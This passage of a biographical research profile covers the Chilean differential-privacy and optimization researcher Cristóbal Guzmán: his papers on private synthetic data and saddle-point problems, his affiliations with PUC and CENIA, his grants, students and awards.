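Tomás González, Guzmán and Courtney Paquette also studied players who each choose probabilities for a long list of options. In *Mirror Descent Algorithms with Nearly Dimension-Independent Rates for Differentially-Private Stochastic Saddle-Point Problems* (2024), they got privacy from random sampling instead of added noise. Their algorithm draws a few options at random according to a player's probabilities and uses the average of the draws in place of the exact probabilities. For a smooth function, $K$ draws shift the expected value by only about $1/K$, however large the number of options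 $d$ is. The error therefore grows with the logarithm of $d$, which researchers had previously achieved only for functions that are linear in each player's choice.

### Synthetic data and rare groups

One of those simpler contests produces synthetic data, which are artificial records with nearly the same statistics as a sensitive dataset. One player proposes a dataset, and the other looks for the statistic it gets most wrong. Guzmán referred to this approach in the title of a seminar he gave at the Instituto de Ingeniería Matemática y Computacional in September 2025, "Differentially-Private Synthetic Data Generation: A Saddle-Point Approach". Once private synthetic data exists, anyone can analyze it as often as they like with no further loss of privacy.

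The statistics here are counts, such as the number of people in a county who are over 60 and have diabetes. Methods usually limit the error in every count to the same fixed amount. An error of 1,000 matters little in a count of 400,000 but makes a count of 200 useless. *PREM* (2025) instead lets the error depend on the size of the count. Guzmán wrote it with Badih Ghazi and five others at Google Research, where he had been a visiting researcher.

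If $f(D)$ is the true count and $f(\hat D)$ the synthetic one, they guarantee that

$$(1-\zeta) f(D) - \alpha \le f(\hat D) \le (1+\zeta) f(D) + \alpha.$$

With $\zeta = 0.1$, each count is within 10% of the truth, plus or minus $\alpha$. $\alpha$ grows only with powers of the logarithms of the number of records, the number of queries and the number of possible records. Going from a million records to a billion less than doubles $\alpha$, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, whereas an error proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ would grow 32-fold. Such slow growth is impossible without the percentage term, because a purely additive error must grow like a power of at least one of those three numbers.

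PREM builds on an earlier method, private multiplicative weights, which starts by giving equal weight to every possible record. In each round it privately finds a count that is badly off, then raises or lowers the weight of every record included in that count. Every round uses up some privacy. To bring the error down to a fraction $\gamma$ of the dataset's size, the method needs about $1/\gamma^2$ rounds. Getting every count in a million records to within 1,000 requires $\gamma = 0.001$, or about a million rounds, while $\gamma = 0.1$ takes about 100.

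An error of 10% of the whole dataset is too large for a rare group's count. Ghazi and colleagues solved this by correcting many rare groups together. Their algorithm goes through the queries and collects those whose counts are too far off in percentage terms. It leaves the records covered by those queries out of later checks, so it never counts them twice. This also limits how often one person's record can affect the outcome, which keeps the privacy loss low even with very many queries.

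At the end of a pass, every possible record belongs to an undercounted group, an overcounted group or an accurate remainder. The largest of the three has at least a third of the synthetic weight. If it's one of the inaccurate groups, the algorithm corrects its weight and makes another pass. If it's the accurate remainder, the algorithm makes those weights final and continues with the other records. Each time it makes weights final, it covers roughly a sixth or more of the remaining real records, so the number of these stages grows only like $\log n$.

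The result is nearly optimal when $\delta$ is positive. With $\delta = 0$, the stricter form of privacy, $\alpha$ still grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the best earlier methods had errors that grew like $n^{2/3}$. Nobody knows the best possible rate for $\delta = 0$.

The guarantee is also far from practical. With a million records, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the constants in the proof make $\alpha$ larger than the dataset. The theorem mainly describes how the error grows, and it gives no useful accuracy guarantee for counts smaller than $\alpha$, however large the dataset is.

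### When the computation is feasible

PREM also keeps a weight for every possible record. Fifty yes-or-no attributes give $2^{50}$ possible records, about a quadrillion. Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan showed in 2011 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can produce accurate private synthetic data for every pair of attributes. Any fast method therefore has to use some structure in the queries.

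In June 2026 Guzmán and five of his PREM co-authors identified one such structure in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026). They draw an incidence graph, which has a dot for each attribute and each query, and connect each query to the attributes it depends on. The running time grows like $2^w$ times a polynomial in the other quantities, where $w$ is the graph's treewidth.

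Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Its definition covers the graph with overlapping groups of dots and arranges the groups in a tree. Any two directly connected dots must share a group, and the groups that contain any given dot must form a connected part of the tree. An arrangement's width is the size of its largest group minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width possible.

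Take a chain of attributes $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{50}$, with one query for each adjacent pair. The first query depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the second on $x_2$ and $x_3$, and so on. The incidence graph is then a path,

$$x_1 - f_1 - x_2 - f_2 - x_3 - \cdots - x_{50}.$$

Groups of two neighbouring dots cover it, so its treewidth is 1.

Now suppose each query has a positive or negative score, and the task is to find the possible record with the highest total. There are $2^{50}$ possible records, too many to check one by one. But only the first query involves $x_1$, so for each value of $x_2$ the algorithm can keep the better choice of $x_1$ and discard the other. It then does the same for $x_2$ and moves along the chain. Each of the 49 links needs four checks, for a total of 196. In a more complicated graph, the algorithm has to store the combinations within a group of dots, which is where the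 $2^w$ comes from.

Ghazi and colleagues use this search in two ways. When there are few queries, they get noisy private answers and then look for a dataset that matches them. That problem has a variable for every possible record, but an equivalent version has only two variables per query and a constraint for every possible record. The search finds a violated constraint without listing them all. When there are few records, they run private multiplicative weights without writing down the weights. They draw sample records as needed, using a similar pass through the graph with sums in place of maxima.

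Both algorithms essentially match the error rates of the best known methods that take exponential time. They also cover several useful cases:

| Queries | Treewidth |
|---|---|
| Counts for a country, its regions and their towns | At most the number of levels |
| Attributes on a tree, with all combinations for each connected pair | Constant |
| Neighbouring cells on a 10 × 10 grid | Of order 10, with 100 attributes |

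The US Census Bureau already had an efficient algorithm for hierarchical counts like those in the first row. Methods based on graphical models gave comparable results for some other queries. The 2026 paper covers such cases with a single measure, using mostly standard techniques, and proves how accurate the results are.

Low treewidth makes the computation faster, but it doesn't remove the error that privacy requires. If each query involves just one attribute, the treewidth is 1, yet with $\delta = 0$ the best possible error still grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Ghazi and colleagues didn't test either algorithm on data.

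### A guide for practitioners

Guzmán also co-wrote a much more practical work, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), with fourteen others, most of them at Google. It came out in December 2025 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. It covers tables, images and text, including text from large language models.

Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic data isn't automatically private. A generative model can memorize its training data and reproduce parts of it. Differential privacy limits this, but someone has to decide what counts as one record. If a customer mentions the same account number in ten chats with a banking assistant, protecting each chat separately may not protect the number. They recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit, or using an even larger unit, whenever possible.

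They consider $\varepsilon$ below 10 reasonable and below 1 strong. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$, while at $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ is weak by itself, which makes their advice on testing more important. Before anyone uses or shares the synthetic data, they want its makers to attack it, for instance by trying to work out whether a particular person was in the original data. They also recommend tracking where the synthetic data goes and checking it against the specific task it is for, because data that looks realistic can still train a poor classifier or give the wrong answer in a statistical test.

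According to the guide, noise can overwhelm the signal in images and long texts, and private training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Fine-tuning a language model privately typically requires at least tens of thousands of protected units. A large company can easily meet that requirement if each unit is a user, but few projects could if each unit is a hospital. Protecting a whole person requires knowing which records are theirs, and real datasets almost never identify people perfectly. The guide does not cover graphs or records of people's movements. It cites interviews in which researchers and data scientists worried that the added noise would lead them to wrong conclusions.

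## What is his role in Chilean research today, and has he spoken publicly about AI?

Most of the people who wrote that guide work at Google, but Guzmán works at PUC. The Instituto de Ingeniería Matemática y Computacional called him an associate professor in August 2025. ANID and the Facultad de Matemáticas UC still list him as an assistant professor, but both profiles are out of date. The faculty's page has hardly changed since 2017, and ANID's still shows Clément Lezane working on the doctorate he defended in July 2025. Two of Guzmán's 2026 papers list PUC as his only affiliation, so he no longer seems to have a second post abroad, as he did while he was at Twente.

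IMC spans mathematics and engineering. Guzmán is a full-time academic in the mathematics faculty, and four of the five master's students ANID lists for him at PUC earned their degrees in engineering.

He still works on both optimization and differential privacy. ML Anthology's index of his machine-learning papers, *Guzman, Cristobal*, lists two from the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. One is PREM, the work on synthetic data. In the other, Guzmán, Juan Pablo Contreras and David Martínez-Rubio study high-order methods, which use a function's curvature, and sometimes higher derivatives, as well as its slope.

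### CENIA

CENIA is Chile's national AI research centre. ANID's fact sheet *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA*, updated in December 2024, lists its sponsors as PUC, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. CENIA employs some researchers full time, but Guzmán is an affiliated academic whose job is at the university.

His link with CENIA probably began between mid-2022 and mid-2023, around the time he came back from Twente. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023), which covers the centre's first year, doesn't list him among its researchers. The next annual report, *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024), covers August 2022 to July 2023 and includes his name. During that second year, CENIA also left PUC, which had housed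 it, and became an independent non-profit corporation.

CENIA divides its research into five lines:

- deep learning for vision and language
- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning
- AI inspired by the brain
- machine learning based on physics
- human-centred AI

Guzmán belongs to the last of these. Its stated aim is to make AI fair, safe and transparent, and to find ways to measure its effects on society. One of its early projects was a public register of the algorithms the Chilean state uses.

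Privacy fits that aim and is the most likely reason he is there, but his work has little in common with most of what the group publishes. For 2023–24, CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) describes papers on detecting bots on Chilean Twitter, on what journalists and their audiences expect when they come across fake content, and on how people experience public services that rely on algorithms. None of the papers it describes for this research line is on ANID's list of Guzmán's publications.

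CENIA also credits him with a collaboration with Mila, the Quebec AI institute, on "new techniques in AI", but gives no further detail. It says that he leads a project called "Information and Computation in Market Design" and that ANID funds it through an Anillo, a grant for research teams.

Market design is the study of the rules that decide who gets what, such as how an auction sets prices or how a school system assigns places. The project uses AI to study how efficient and fair such rules are. ANID's list of Guzmán's projects doesn't include it, though the list may just be out of date. He had already written on the subject, in work on pricing in networks whose links belong to operators with their own interests.

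His rank at CENIA is unclear. ANID's fact sheet lists him among thirteen "young researchers", the grade below associate, while CENIA's 2024 report lists him as an associate researcher. CENIA promoted three young researchers to associate that year without naming them, so he may have been one of them. But a table in the same report lists twelve of the thirteen young researchers as associates, which is more than three promotions can explain, so CENIA probably uses the word "associate" loosely.

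CENIA is the most reliable source on whether he is still a member, and its latest evidence is that report, dated March 2025. He lists only PUC on the two 2026 papers, but he could still belong to CENIA, because academics don't always list their research centre on every paper.

He also doesn't appear in CENIA's descriptions of its more visible projects. These include Latam-GPT, an open-source language model that CENIA is developing with institutions in more than ten countries, and a translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, two of Chile's indigenous languages.

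### Grants and projects

Guzmán has won three grants from FONDECYT, Chile's main public fund for individual research projects. IMC dates them to 2017, 2021 and 2025. The first was an Iniciación grant, for researchers early in their careers, and the other two were Regular grants.

IMC doesn't give the grants' subjects. ANID lists seven projects by title, but without dates, funding schemes or his role in each, so matching them to the grants takes some guesswork. "Algorithmic Stability and Differential Privacy in Optimization, Machine Learning and Market Equilibria" would fit the 2021 grant, which came the year after his paper on the stability of SGD. "Expanding the Scope of First-Order Methods in Optimization, Learning and Beyond" would fit the 2017 grant. None of the titles clearly matches the 2025 grant.

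Three of the other projects are about optimization itself: saddle-point algorithms for large problems, accelerated first-order methods, and the limits of linear programming, in which both the function being optimized and the constraints are linear. Another, on "adaptive dynamics and equilibrium in network flow games", is on the same subject as his first paper with Cominetti. Guzmán may have participated in some of these projects without leading them.

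The seventh is a Millennium Nucleus, a publicly funded Chilean research group, on discovering structures in complex data. ANID also lists a paper by him on a related problem called seriation, which means putting objects in order knowing only how similar each pair is. An archaeologist might use it to arrange graves by date, assuming that graves with similar pottery are close in time. Guzmán's paper deals with the circular version, in which the order forms a loop.

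ANID records only one industry project for Guzmán. In 2018–19 he directed an exploratory analysis of production data from the Rosario plant of Agrosuper, a Chilean meat producer.

### Students

ANID lists seven students, and the most recent of them started in 2021:

| Student | Degree | Years | Thesis subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javiera Riffo | MSc, PUC | 2018–20 | Inspection games |
| Santiago Armstrong | MSc, PUC | 2019–20 | Finding hidden thread-like structure from pairwise correlations |
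| Patricio Ulloa | MSc, PUC | 2019–21 | Stability of SGD, with uses in private data analysis |
| Juan Pablo Flores | MSc, PUC | 2019–22 | Stability and privacy in non-Euclidean optimization |
| Tomás González | MSc, PUC | 2021–22 | Private optimization of non-convex functions |
| Giorgio Micali | MSc, Twente | 2021–22 | Membership inference attacks and private synthetic data |
| Clément Lezane | PhD, Twente | 2021–25 | Non-Euclidean stochastic convex optimization |

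Riffo's thesis is the furthest from the rest of Guzmán's work. It is about Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond to it. Suppose a company gains 2 by breaking a rule but is fined 10 if caught. If an inspector commits to visiting each company with a probability above 20%, companies that break the rule lose money on average. An inspector who makes one visit a day can therefore deter up to four companies by choosing among them at random, which gives each a 25% chance of a visit. With five companies, the chance falls to 20% and they would break even. Riffo studied a dynamic version, in which the game unfolds over time, and ANID's list of Guzmán's publications includes a paper on nearly the same subject.

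Most of the later theses are about privacy. Micali's also deals with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a dataset.

González wrote his thesis on private non-convex optimization, the subject of a paper he published with Guzmán and four others at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. González says IMC gave him its Best Student Award that year. He also won a graduate fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University.

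González is now a PhD student in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, supervised by Aaditya Ramdas and Giulia Fanti. He says he spent the summer of 2026 as an intern at Google Research in New York. He has stayed in the same field, publishing one paper in 2025 on auditing, or testing whether an algorithm is as private as claimed, and another on Private Evolution, a way of generating private synthetic data. The full version of his work with Guzmán and Courtney Paquette on private saddle-point problems appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization* in 2026.

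Flores also seems to have continued working with Guzmán. dblp lists a 2025 preprint by Guzmán, Mario Bravo and a Juan P. Flores-Mella, who is probably the same person. It covers the projected Langevin algorithm, which takes downhill steps, adds random noise to each, and moves back to the feasible set whenever a step leaves it. The noise keeps the algorithm from settling on a single point, but the probability distribution of its position does settle. The preprint studies how long that takes and how much privacy the noise provides.

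### Awards

The most recent award CENIA mentions is a 2024 research prize from PUC's mathematics faculty for his work in convex optimization, machine learning and private data analysis. The prize is internal, so it shows how his own university regards him. Two other CENIA researchers, Paula Aguirre and Mircea Petrache, also received prizes from the faculty that year.

ANID lists three distinctions for Guzmán from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Two are for reviewing other people's papers. He was among the top 200 reviewers in 2018 and the top 400 in 2019, and received free registration both times. The 2018 ranking rewarded careful and useful reviewing, using scores from the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews.

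The third, in 2020, was for research. NeurIPS chose one of his papers as a spotlight, which came with a ten-minute talk. ANID says spotlights go to the top 3% of papers. It doesn't name his paper, but it is almost certainly *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, which came out that year. A spotlight reflects reviewers' opinions of a paper before publication, so it is weak evidence of how much other researchers later used it.

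ANID also counts his 2019 visit to the Simons Institute as a distinction, since it came with a scholarship. The oldest distinction listed is from 2008, when the Universidad de Chile named him its best teaching assistant based on student evaluations.

### Public statements on AI

Guzmán doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about AI risk, alignment or regulation, or about Chile's data protection law, whether in an interview, column, hearing or open letter.

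Some of his colleagues have public roles. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, helped update Chile's national AI policy. He and Claudia López, who co-leads the human-centred AI line, also testified in the Senate on a bill to regulate AI. CENIA names several other people who took part in policy work, but not Guzmán. At PUC, Pablo Barceló has become director of AI in the office of the vice-rector for digital intelligence, according to the Instituto de Ingeniería Matemática y Computacional.

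He may still have given a minor interview. CENIA says 20 of its members spoke to the media in its third year, but it doesn't name them all.

Guzmán's September 2025 talk at IMC on synthetic data was technical. He planned to begin with known attacks on private data and then present the results on relative error from PREM. The December 2025 guide for practitioners is the closest he has come to giving public advice.
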